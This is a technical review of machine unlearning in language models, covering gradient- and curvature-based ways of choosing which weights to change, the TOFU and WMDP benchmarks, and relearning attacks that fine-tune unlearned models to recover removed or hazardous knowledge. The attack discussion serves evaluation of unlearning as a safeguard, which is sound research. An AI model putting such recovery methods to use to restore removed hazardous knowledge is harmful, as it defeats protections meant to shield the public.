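# Gradient-based and alternative ways of locating the weights to change in machine unlearning

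## What is machine unlearning, and why might it matter which weights change?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. Much of the early interest came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their data, but a model that memorised the data may still reproduce it after a company has deleted it from its databases. Large language models raised further concerns, since they also memorise copyrighted books and pick up knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data would solve these problems, but it costs too much to do for every request.

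*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) takes that retrained model as the standard, so after unlearning, a model should behave as if it had never seen the unwanted examples. This standard suits a request to delete one person's records but fits hazardous knowledge less well, because nobody can list every document from which a model learned virology. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for comparing unlearning methods, treats such cases as a separate, open-ended task of erasing a concept or ability without a complete list of the text behind it.

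### Weights, losses and gradients

A neural network computes its output using weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them. Training tries to reduce the loss, a single number that is high when the model predicts badly. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or part of a word), averaged over the text. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network. Training then uses the entries to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

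Unlearning usually works with two collections of examples. The forget set holds the examples whose influence or content the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples on which it should keep performing as before. The gradient of the ordinary training loss on the forget set is the forget gradient, and on the retain set the retain gradient. Most methods then minimise a new loss, a forget term plus a weighted retain term, and the gradient of that new loss is the unlearning gradient. In the notation of Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, the common choices are these:

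- Gradient ascent minimises $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ on the forget set, which is ordinary training run backwards.
- Gradient difference (GradDiff) does the same and adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) minimises $\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta\right)$ on the forget set, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model and $\beta$ a constant.
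- SimNPO drops the original model from that formula and adjusts for the length of the answer instead.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the network's internal activations. It pushes them toward a random direction on forget text and holds them to their original values on retain text, as *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it.

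Gradient ascent keeps moving the weights even after the model has forgotten an example, because its loss has no lower limit and its gradient does not shrink. Zhang and colleagues found that under gradient ascent a model's general performance quickly fell to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. NPO slows this down. Its gradient on an example equals the gradient-ascent gradient times the factor $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and falls toward 0 as the answer becomes less likely. NPO therefore changes how much each example counts, but for any one example it pushes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, so it doesn't affect which weights that example changes. RMU does affect this, though coarsely, because it computes its loss at an intermediate layer and the gradient of the forget term cannot reach any later layer.

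### What the gradient of a weight matrix consists of

Most weights in a language model sit in linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a matrix. At token $t$ the layer receives the input activation $a_t$ and produces $y_t = W a_t$. Backpropagation delivers the output gradient $g_t = \partial L/\partial y_t$, which tells how the loss $L$ would respond to a change in each output. The weight $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, so at token $t$ a small change in it moves output $i$ by that change times $a_{t,j}$. Summing the effect over tokens gives

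$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_t g_{t,i}\,a_{t,j}, \qquad \text{or for the whole matrix} \qquad \nabla_W L = \sum_t g_t\,a_t^{\top}.$$

Each token thus contributes an outer product, a matrix in which each row is the activation scaled by one entry of the output gradient. A weight has a large forget gradient when its input is active on the same tokens where changing its output would strongly affect the loss. The formula does not account for how often that input is active on other text.

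Because the update is a sum of outer products, one per token, its rank cannot exceed the number of tokens. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, note that most tokens have output gradients near zero, so a matrix of much lower rank approximates the update well. Their plots of updates show stripes along rows and columns. For example, one strongly active input affects a whole column of weights at once.

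### What a method can do with a choice of weights

Plain gradient training already favours some weights implicitly, since those with larger gradient entries change more. Localisation is any procedure that explicitly determines which weights, neurons or layers an unlearning method may change. Methods use the result in different ways, and a localisation signal that works well for one use may not work well for another.

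A weight mask limits which weights unlearning can change. The method computes the usual unlearning gradient, multiplies it entry by entry with a list of ones and zeros, and updates only the weights marked with a one. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) mentions several recent methods that apply the losses above only to weights with high Fisher information, a score that researchers usually estimate from squared gradients. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, describes a more elaborate scheme that freezes the weights most important to general performance, applies gradient ascent to those tied to the forget set, and trains the rest on retained knowledge.

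Other methods skip the training and edit the weights directly, by setting the chosen ones to zero or shrinking them. This is quick, but it relies entirely on the localisation being right, because no later step corrects a bad choice. Even after a good choice, the model may relearn what was removed. Sondej and Yang cite work by Lo and colleagues in which a model that had lost the neurons for a concept soon relearned it by repurposing neurons with a similar meaning.

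A method can also leave every weight free to change and modify the update instead. One technique subtracts the part of the update that points along the retain gradient. The outer-product form allows finer control, since a method can remove selected directions from $a_t$ and $g_t$ before multiplying them. These methods localise the update by restricting which patterns of change are allowed, without selecting particular weights.

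### How researchers measure forgetting

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is one of two benchmarks that recur in this literature. It contains generated profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each. Researchers first train a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, a model trained only on the remaining ones provides an exact standard of comparison. The drawback is that the knowledge is artificial and entered the model late.

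WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge that models already have. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote its four-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to lie close to dangerous knowledge without containing it. (They describe 4,157 questions; Dorna and colleagues count 3,668.) Guessing yields 25%, so the target after unlearning is an accuracy near 25%. Li and colleagues favour unlearning over training a model to refuse because a user who tricks a model out of refusing gains little if the knowledge is gone, although it is hard to confirm that it is gone.

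WMDP accuracy measures only whether a model can recognise the right option. Answer probability, the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the correct answer, comes closer to measuring recall, and it detects changes too small to alter the model's top choice. Sondej and Yang tried a loss that directly lowered the model's score for the correct token, and it strongly prevented recall, but the model could still recognise the answer in a list. Small reductions per token also compound over a long answer. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) calculate in *RepSelect* that a 13% cut in per-token probability leaves a 50-token answer with about 0.1% of its original probability.

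Extraction strength measures how much of a text a model has memorised. It equals 1 minus the fraction of an answer that the model must see to complete the rest correctly, so a 20-token answer that the model can finish after the first 5 tokens scores 0.75. Dorna and colleagues checked 12 measures on 30 models trained on the target knowledge and 30 that were not. They also tested whether each measure's results held after further training and after rounding the weights to lower precision. Extraction strength was the most reliable overall, scoring 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.72 for plain probability. This ranking is based on TOFU and a model with one billion weights.

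### Why a low score does not show removal

After unlearning, a model may fail a question because its weights no longer store the answer, or because unlearning trained it not to produce an answer they still store. Accuracy on the forget set is equally low in both cases, so researchers follow unlearning with a relearning attack, which fine-tunes the model to try to bring the removed knowledge back. Unlearning is more robust when less of that knowledge returns.

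Some attacks can reverse unlearning without using any forgotten examples. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) took image classifiers whose accuracy on the forget set had dropped to around 50% and fine-tuned them on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forget set returned to nearly 100%. A model retrained from scratch without the forget set stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the retain set cannot have supplied the missing information.

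If an attacker trains on forgotten examples, a high score afterwards might only mean that the attack taught the model the answers again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that rules this out. They took independent facts, such as the years of unrelated historical events, unlearned all of them, retrained the model on four fifths (628 facts) and tested it on the other 157. Because knowing the year of one event does not help anyone guess the year of another, any recovery on the tested facts must come from what the weights still held. Sondej and Yang later took the same approach in their own attacks.

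They applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model, and kept only runs that lowered its accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. For knowledge from the original training, the attack restored at least 88% of the accuracy that the untouched model reached after the same retraining. For random birthdays that they had first taught the model by fine-tuning, the figure was below 35% for gradient difference and wrong answers, though still high for RMU. The two lower figures are close to guessing, since a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same attack. An error in the first version of the birthday data had hidden this contrast between original training and fine-tuning, according to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post on the same experiments. The contrast is a good reason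 to distrust robustness results on TOFU, and Sondej and colleagues avoid TOFU for this reason.

Recovering the knowledge proves that it remained after unlearning, but it may still remain if the attack fails. Deeb and Roger point out that if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not expose the others.

### Why comparisons need matched disruption

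Damaging a model badly enough will make it fail the forget set. Disruption is the damage that unlearning does to performance elsewhere, and a method that causes more of it will often seem to forget more. In the benchmark of Dorna and colleagues, GradDiff had the best forgetting score, 0.97, but its overall score was below 0.01. A model that had never seen the forget set scored 0.31 on forgetting, so GradDiff had overshot. A fair comparison, called matched disruption, allows each method the same amount of damage and then measures how much it forgot and how much came back.

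The size of the allowance matters too. Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times and followed each run with the same attack. Forgetting that happened before the retain loss had risen by 0.1% survived, but most later forgetting was reversible. They think this explains why Deeb and Roger saw near-total recovery with a 5% allowance. But when they held older methods to 0.1%, none lowered WMDP accuracy by more than one percentage point, so they allowed those methods 3%, and their main comparison therefore favours the older methods. Sondej and colleagues later used the same limit for every method, stopping training once the model's predictions on 128 passages of Wikipedia text had drifted from the original's by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions) of 0.01. Because papers use such different limits, their results are hard to compare.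 A limit measured on general text may also miss damage to knowledge close to the forget set, such as harmless biology.

### Where the choice of weights comes in

Another experiment by Deeb and Roger shows how much can depend on which weights unlearning changes. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, while accuracy on the other birthdays was 82%. The facts were still stored in the first half, and retraining on some of them quickly brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of a model's output alone cannot distinguish this kind of obfuscation from erasure.

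Editing the wrong weights can also damage other knowledge. Sondej and Yang estimated from the overlap between the weight updates for two facts that unlearning Paris as the capital of France weakened Madrid as the capital of Spain 84% as strongly. They argue that an attacker can most easily repair such shared mechanisms, because almost any related text activates them.

None of this guarantees that a fact is stored in a small, identifiable set of weights. Experiments still need to test whether any signal locates the weights to change better than the plain gradient does. They also need to test whether modifying the gradient makes forgetting last, regardless of whether it helps locate those weights.

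## How does a gradient single out weights?

The forget gradient predicts how the loss on the forget set will respond to small changes in the weights. If $g_i$ is the forget gradient of weight $\theta_i$, and unlearning changes each weight by a small amount $\delta_i$, the loss $L$ becomes approximately

$$L(\theta+\delta) \approx L(\theta) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

This first-order expansion treats the loss as linear in the weights and adds up each weight's separate effect. It leads to two scores, and which one makes sense depends on what a method will do to the weights it selects.

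Plain gradient attribution scores each weight by the size of its gradient, $|g_i|$. This is the natural score if the unlearning method will train the selected weights. Moving a weight by a small fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the forget loss raises that loss by about $\varepsilon|g_i|$. A gradient ascent step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weight by $\eta g_i$ and so raises the loss by about $\eta g_i^2$. Both increases rank the weights in the same order. So if a mask lets only $k$ weights change, the forget loss rises fastest, at least at first, when those are the $k$ weights with the largest $|g_i|$.

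If the method instead deletes a weight by setting it to zero, the change is $\delta_i = -\theta_i$ and the loss changes by about $-g_i\theta_i$, so the score is gradient times weight.

If three weights are 0.1, 1.0 and 3.0, and their forget gradients are 0.9, -0.4 and 0.1, ranking by gradient size selects the first weight. Ranking by gradient times weight, which gives 0.09, -0.4 and 0.3, selects the second, whose deletion should raise the forget loss by 0.4. Deleting the first would do little because it is already close to zero. Deleting the third should lower the forget loss by 0.3, so a method that ranks these products by absolute value may delete weights whose removal makes the model better at the material it should forget. The estimate for the third weight is also the least reliable, because gradients predict the effect of small changes and 3.0 is a large one.

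The two scores also depend differently on scale. Many networks contain ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights going into such a neuron by 10 and dividing those coming out by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes. But the gradients of the incoming weights become 10 times smaller and those of the outgoing weights 10 times larger, while gradient times weight stays the same. The weights selected by a single threshold on gradient size across a whole network therefore depend partly on the scale of each layer.

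### Masks made from the size of the gradient

The best-known method of this kind is saliency unlearning. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, developed it for image classifiers and image generators. Their mask is

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |g_i| \ge \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the threshold $\gamma$ is by default the median, so that half the weights stay free. SalUn computes the mask once, on the original model. It then gives each forget image a random wrong label, trains on these images together with the retain set, and multiplies every update by the mask. The forget gradient thus decides which weights may change, but the gradient of a different loss decides how they change.

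Their main test removed a random 10% of the training images from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They compared the result with a model retrained without those images on four measures: accuracy on the forget set, on the retain set and on new images, and the score of a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data. Averaged over the four measures, random labelling differed from the retrained model by 7.15 percentage points without the mask and 1.15 with it. Nearly all of the improvement came from the attack score, which fell from 37.4 to 14.4, close to the retrained model's 12.9. The gap in forget accuracy did not change.

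The mask helped other methods less. It reduced the average gap from 4.12 to 4.06 for gradient ascent and from 3.78 to 2.37 for plain fine-tuning on the retain set. The average gap for fine-tuning shrank even though accuracy on new images dropped from 94.1% to 89.9%, further from the retrained model's accuracy than before.

Masking also adds a setting to tune, the fraction of weights to freeze. SalUn forgot too much when too many weights were free and too little when too few were. The best fraction to freeze grew with the size of the forget set. In classification, Fan and colleagues searched over fractions from 10% to 90%, so they tuned the masked method in a way they could not tune the unmasked one. They compared the mask with a random one only through sample pictures from an image generator, where the random mask produced some noisy images. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains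 Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) later found that a forgotten class was about equally recoverable after SalUn, a random mask and no mask. SalUn's main experiments do not include a relearning attack.

Fan and colleagues also tried replacing the all-or-nothing mask with a penalty on the total absolute change in the weights, $\beta\lVert\theta-\theta_o\rVert_1$, where $\theta_o$ are the original weights. After each update, this version moves every weight back toward its original value by a fixed amount, or all the way if the weight has changed by less than that amount. The selection therefore emerges during training. This version did worse than the hard mask, with an average gap of 2.19 against 1.15.

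Tran and Le (2025), in *WSS-CL*, kept the gradient score but replaced the threshold with a smooth function,

$$m_i = \left|2\left(\sigma(g_i)-0.5\right)\right|, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The gradients 0.9, -0.4 and 0.1 become mask values of 0.42, 0.20 and 0.05. For small gradients, the mask value is almost exactly $|g_i|/2$. Individual weights in a large trained network usually have gradients far below 1, so unless the gradients are rescaled first, the mask shrinks every update as well as favouring some weights.

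WSS-CL first trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on forget images. It then pushes the internal representations of forget and retain images apart, and applies the mask in this second phase. Tran and Le ran the method without a mask, with a hard mask and with the soft one, which allows a direct comparison:

| Average gap to the retrained model | No mask | Hard mask | Soft mask |
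|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% forgotten | 1.60 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% forgotten | 1.85 | 1.93 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% forgotten | 2.66 | 2.81 | 2.53 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% forgotten | 4.64 | 5.17 | 3.44 |

The hard mask made results slightly worse in three of the four settings. The soft mask gave the best results in all four, though mostly by a small margin, and Tran and Le's tables don't show the spread between runs. When they ran SalUn, it scored 2.20 in the first setting. The unmasked version of their method already had most of the advantage over SalUn, so most of that advantage must come from the new training losses. They ran no relearning test either.

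### Where the gradient vanishes

A weight can matter a great deal to the forget set and still have almost no forget gradient. One reason is that tokens the model has memorised almost perfectly contribute very little to that gradient. If a language model gives the correct token probability $p$, the derivative of its loss $-\log p$ with respect to the token's raw score (its value before the model converts scores to probabilities) is $-(1-p)$, which has size 0.5 at $p=0.5$ but only 0.01 at $p=0.99$. Backpropagation starts from these derivatives, so the tokens that the model predicts badly dominate the forget gradient.

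The same thing happens inside the network wherever a function has levelled off. Suppose the probability of a secret depends on one neuron's activation $a$ as $1-e^{-5a}$. At $a=1$, the probability is 0.993 but the slope is only 0.034. Gradient times activation predicts that switching the neuron off would lower the probability by 0.034, but the probability would fall to zero.

Integrated gradients avoid this error by measuring the slope at several points between zero and the actual activation. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, used them to find neurons that store private information. For a neuron with activation $\beta$, their score is

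$$\text{Att} = \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{j}{m}\beta\right)}{\partial a},$$

where $P$ is the probability of the private text as a function of the neuron's activation and $m=20$. With more and more steps the sum approaches $P(\beta)-P(0)$, the true effect of switching off this one neuron while the others stay as they are. In the example above, 20 steps give 0.87 instead of 0.034. For a secret of several tokens, such as a phone number, Wu and colleagues add up the gradients of each token's log-probability. When there are several secrets, each one votes for its highest-scoring neurons. DEPN then sets the neurons with the most votes to zero, with no further training.

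They tested this on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, after training it on emails from the company Enron. They measured a phone number's exposure by its rank when the model ordered all possible numbers by likelihood. Each extra unit of exposure means the number is twice as close to the top of the list. Switching off 200 neurons reduced the average exposure of 20 numbers from 15.7 to 9.8, which moved a typical number about 60 times further down the list. The exposure was 1.6 for a model not trained on the emails. Perplexity on other emails, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 3.07 to 3.11.

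Switching off the same number of random neurons reduced exposure to 12.5, about half the reduction from switching off the chosen ones. Exact recall of a phone number seems easy to disturb, so only the other half is evidence for the localisation. The effect also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Exposure fell from 12.5 to 9.8 with "Contact me at", which introduced the numbers in the emails, but only from 13.4 to 13.0 with "My phone number is". For 1,000 numbers at once, switching off 2,000 neurons lowered exposure from 8.3 to 8.0 and raised perplexity to 3.81. Wu and colleagues did not test relearning, but the results with other prompts suggest that much of the information remained in the model.

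### Weights that both sets use

Some weights have a large forget gradient because nearly all text depends on them, and the forget gradient alone does not distinguish them from weights that only the forget set uses. The first-order expansion of the retain loss shows the cost. A gradient-ascent step on the forget set changes the retain loss by about

$$\eta\sum_i g^{f}_i\,g^{r}_i,$$

where $g^f$ is the forget gradient and $g^r$ the retain gradient. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step damages both sets.

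Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, deal with this at the level of modules, which are whole blocks of weights. They wanted a model to forget where J.K. Rowling lives, for example, but still know which books she wrote. Their method, MemFlex, works as follows:

1. Replace the correct answers in the forget set with random ones, compute the gradient of the loss, and average over five such replacements. Do the same for the retain set.
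2. For each module, compute the cosine between the two averaged gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, and the average size of the one from the forget set.
3. Unlearn only in modules where the cosine is below one threshold and the size is above another.

A model that knows a fact well has a high loss on a random answer, so the gradient does not vanish as the ordinary forget gradient would. But this gradient shows which weights to change to teach the model a wrong answer, and these may not be the weights that store the right one.

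On copyrighted books, MemFlex and gradient difference both made Llama 2 7B fail nearly all the questions it should forget, but MemFlex kept 80% of the answers it should retain, against 64% for gradient difference. On private details of invented authors, MemFlex kept 82% against 66% but also forgot less, 83% against 90%, so part of that gain may come from gentler unlearning. Even on the books, MemFlex did damage, raising perplexity on the retained answers from about 1 to about a million, though gradient difference raised it further. Tian and colleagues had taught the models this material through small add-on matrices and confined unlearning to them, so MemFlex chose only among a limited set of recently trained weights. Their main experiments don't include a relearning attack.

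Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, derive a score for single weights. They imagine multiplying one weight by $1+\mu$, letting the model readjust so that its retain loss is again as low as possible, and then measuring how much the forget loss has changed. Working this out exactly would require the second derivatives of the retain loss with respect to every pair of weights. They replace these with a single constant $\gamma$, keep only the terms that matter when $\mu$ is small, and arrive at

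$$S_i \propto \theta_i\,g^{f}_i - \frac{1}{\gamma}\,g^{r}_i\,g^{f}_i.$$

The first term is gradient times weight, which Jia and colleagues identify with SNIP, an earlier score for choosing which weights to prune. The second term accounts for the readjustment. The score equals $g^f_i(\theta_i - g^r_i/\gamma)$, which is gradient times weight after one step on the weight to lower the retain loss. WAGLE ranks weights by the absolute value of $S_i$ and trains only the top ones, using any of the usual unlearning losses.

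WAGLE's behaviour depends almost entirely on $\gamma$. For TOFU and WMDP, Jia and colleagues set it to $10^{-6}$. The second term then outweighs the first for any weight whose retain gradient is more than a millionth of the weight, and the ranking favours weights with large gradients on both the forget and retain sets, which is nearly the opposite of MemFlex's criterion. For removing the Harry Potter books, they found that a large $\gamma$ worked better and used $10^4$, which effectively reduces the score to gradient times weight. The best masks left 80% to 95% of the weights free to change, so with a small $\gamma$ WAGLE mostly freezes a minority of weights that have almost no gradient on at least one set.

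On TOFU, the mask raised the average forgetting score by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each of the three unlearning losses. It also preserved other knowledge slightly better, and clearly better with NPO (0.62 with the mask, 0.56 without it and 0.42 with a random mask). The gains on WMDP were larger and were mainly in retained knowledge. With gradient difference, accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, was 55% with the mask and 45% without it, compared with 58% for the original model. Accuracy on the hazardous biology questions was similar, at 32% and 34%. It's not obvious why freezing weights with small gradients should protect general knowledge this much, and without a random mask in the WMDP comparison, we can't tell whether freezing any 5% to 20% of the weights would work as well. The main experiments do not test relearning.

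Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, divide where WAGLE multiplies. Their score is

$$R_i = \frac{|g^{f}_i|}{|g^{r}_i|+\epsilon},$$

with $\epsilon$ set at the 5th percentile of the retain gradients' sizes so that the ratio cannot explode. It selects weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set. However, a weight that hardly matters to either can also score highly. Suppose the three weights from the first example have retain gradients of 0.6, -0.05 and 0.02. The scores then disagree as follows, leaving out $\epsilon$:

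| Score | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1.0 | Weight 3.0 | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of forget gradient (SalUn) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| WAGLE with $\gamma=10^{4}$ | 0.09 | -0.40 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| WAGLE with $\gamma=10^{-6}$ | -540,000 | -20,000 | -2,000 | 0.1 |
| Gradient ratio | 1.5 | 8 | 5 | 1.0 |

If these three weights formed a module, the cosine between their forget and retain gradients would be 0.94, and MemFlex would probably freeze all of them. (This uses the ordinary gradients in place of MemFlex's random answers.)

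Anjarlekar and Pombra select weights by the ratio, add random noise to them, and then train only those weights with an ordinary unlearning loss. The noise is meant to counter the vanishing gradient. A model that has already learned both sets has a low loss and small gradients, and moving the selected weights away from their trained values makes the gradients of the unlearning loss larger.

One study compared several ways of choosing weights on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, using NPO. The original model answered 45% of the cybersecurity questions correctly and scored 58.5% on MMLU.

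| Weights trained | WMDP accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Random | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| Largest forget gradient | 27.4% | 56.5% |
| WAGLE | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| Gradient ratio | 28.0% | 57.0% |
| All, with noise | 27.5% | 57.4% |
| Gradient ratio, with noise | 26.0% | 57.7% |

Without noise, selecting by the ratio was no better than training every weight, and plain gradient size did about as well as WAGLE. The full method was best, but it beat adding noise to all the weights by only 1.5 points on WMDP and 0.3 on MMLU. With roughly 2,000 questions in this part of WMDP, sampling error alone is about one point. The random mask looks worse at forgetting, but it also did the least damage, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would forget if all the methods did equal damage.

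The ratio had a clearer advantage on TOFU, where the model was trained to decline questions about the forgotten authors. Models trained on only the selected weights gave the right keywords in 93% of retained answers, with or without noise, compared with 87% after training all weights without noise and 88.5% with it. On the forget set, the full method cut the rate of right keywords from 95% to 1.5%.

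But their estimate of how confidently the model predicts the correct keywords when those come up in the answer text fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. The model had apparently learned to decline to answer while keeping most of what it knew. A relearning attack would test this directly, but their main experiments do not include one.

### What a gradient at one point cannot show

All of the masks above rely on gradients computed at or near the original model. SalUn, WAGLE and the ratio method select weights before the first unlearning step and keep that selection fixed, even though the gradient changes as the weights change. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation holds only for small changes in a weight, but the training that follows doesn't limit how much a weight can change.

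The first-order expansion also leaves out interactions between weights. If two neurons store the same fact and either is enough to produce it, switching off one changes nothing, so both get a score near zero, even though switching off both would remove the fact. Integrated gradients have the same problem if they follow one neuron at a time, because switching off either neuron has no effect while the other still works. These methods could therefore find no important weights for a fact that the model stores redundantly.

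A further problem affects every score that uses the retain gradient to decide which weights to protect. By the end of training, the average gradient on the training data is close to zero. If one retained example would push a weight up by 2 and another would push it down by 2, the average is 0, and the weight looks irrelevant to the retain set even though both examples depend on it. Jia and colleagues note that retain gradients are small on TOFU, where the retain set closely resembles the data the model was trained on. The gradient ratio can then be large just because the retain gradients cancelled out. Changing such a weight slightly barely affects the retain loss, but a larger change can raise it a lot, depending on how sharply the loss curves upward. Fisher scores are meant to capture this curvature by squaring each example's gradient before averaging, so that opposite pushes no longer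 cancel.

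## What does curvature add to the gradient?

Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. It can therefore show that a weight still matters even though its gradient is close to zero. Adding it to the first-order expansion gives

$$L(\theta+\delta) \approx L(\theta)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i+\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j.$$

Here $H_{ij}$, an entry of the Hessian matrix, is the rate at which the gradient of weight $i$ changes with weight $j$. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, so every practical method approximates it. The approximation that takes the least compute keeps only the diagonal entries $H_{ii}$ and estimates them from squared gradients.

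### Fisher information

The diagonal Fisher information of a weight is its average squared gradient over $N$ examples, where $\ell_n$ is the loss on example $n$:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_n}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2.$$

Suppose two retained examples have losses $\frac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $\frac12(\theta+1)^2$, and the weight $\theta$ is at 0. Their gradients of -1 and +1 cancel, yet moving the weight to 1 doubles the average loss from 0.5 to 1. Averaging the squared gradients gives $F=1$, which in this case equals the curvature.

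The match is exact only under certain conditions, mainly that the labels are distributed as the model predicts. It fails on a single memorised token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the curvature with respect to that token's raw score is $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$, while the squared gradient is $0.01^2=0.0001$, about 100 times smaller. Squaring therefore doesn't restore gradients that have vanished. One remedy is to draw the labels from the model's predictions when computing the gradients, so that unlikely tokens sometimes count as correct.

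### Using curvature to choose weights

Selective synaptic dampening picks weights by their Fisher information and then shrinks them, with no further training. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, developed it for image classifiers. They compute the Fisher information over the forget set, $F^f_i$, and over the whole training set, $F^D_i$. The method changes a weight only if $F^f_i > \alpha F^D_i$, and multiplies it by

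$$\beta_i = \min\left(\frac{\lambda F^D_i}{F^f_i},\,1\right).$$

With $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$, a weight that is 5 times as important to the forget set as to the training data doesn't change, and one that is 20 times as important shrinks to 5% of its value. Foster and colleagues scaled the shrinkage by relative importance so that weights just over the threshold would change less than weights far over it. But with these values, which they used for their smaller network on most tasks, every selected weight loses at least 90% of its value, so the method nearly sets them all to zero.

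Comparing with the whole training set lets a company compute $F^D$ once and then delete the data. It also limits the method, because the training set includes the forget set. If the forget set is a fraction $s$ of the data, $F^f_i/F^D_i$ cannot exceed $1/s$. So if a tenth of the data is to be forgotten, a threshold of 10 would select no weights.

The method changed only 1.7% of the weights to remove the class "rocket" from a 100-class classifier. Accuracy on rockets fell from 81% to 0, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%. A membership inference attack flagged 2.2% of the rocket images as training data, compared with 93.4% before unlearning and 1.0% for a retrained model. Foster and colleagues did not test relearning. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (2024) later extended the method by replacing the Fisher information with the gradient of the size of the model's output,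 which requires no labels.

The ratio of forget to retain importance also has a theoretical justification. In *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) derived the small step that brings a model's outputs closest to those of a model retrained without the forget set. It combines an ordinary training step on the retain set with a gradient-ascent step on the forget set, and multiplies the latter by $H^f(H^r)^{-1}$, the forget curvature times the inverse of the retain curvature. This enlarges changes that matter for forgetting and shrinks changes that would hurt retained performance. The derivation requires both curvatures at the retrained model, which is not available, so they use Fisher estimates from the original model and turn the product into a mask that selects the weights where $F^f_i/F^r_i\ge\gamma$.

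As written, though, their formula sums the gradients over examples before squaring. Opposite gradients then cancel again, and the score is just the square of Anjarlekar and Pombra's gradient ratio (without its $\epsilon$). Even when the gradients are squared before summing, a mask based only on Fisher information from the forget set can be nearly the same as one based on gradient size.

Huang and colleagues tested the mask by making a classifier unlearn a random 10% of its training images from TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes. Adding the mask to the rest of their method reduced the average gap to a retrained model from 4.67 to 3.85 percentage points. As with SalUn, most of the improvement came from a smaller gap on the membership attack, but the gap in forget accuracy grew from 10.2 to 11.7 points.

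*Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong, 2025) selects weights by the curvature of the training loss alone. The abstract recommends the weights with the largest Hessian diagonal, but the paper's argument and results support choosing those with the smallest. The argument is that a second-order update divides the gradient by the curvature, so weights in flat directions move furthest. Selecting by curvature alone ignores the gradient, so it can also pick weights that the model hardly uses. These have low curvature too, and changing them would not remove anything.

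They also argue that this choice should make unlearning robust, because a weight in a flat region of the training loss cannot also be in a flat region of the forget loss. But reversing the sign of a loss does not change the size of its curvature, so a direction that is flat for ordinary training on the forget set is just as flat for gradient ascent. Their experiments do not test relearning, so the claim has no empirical support either.

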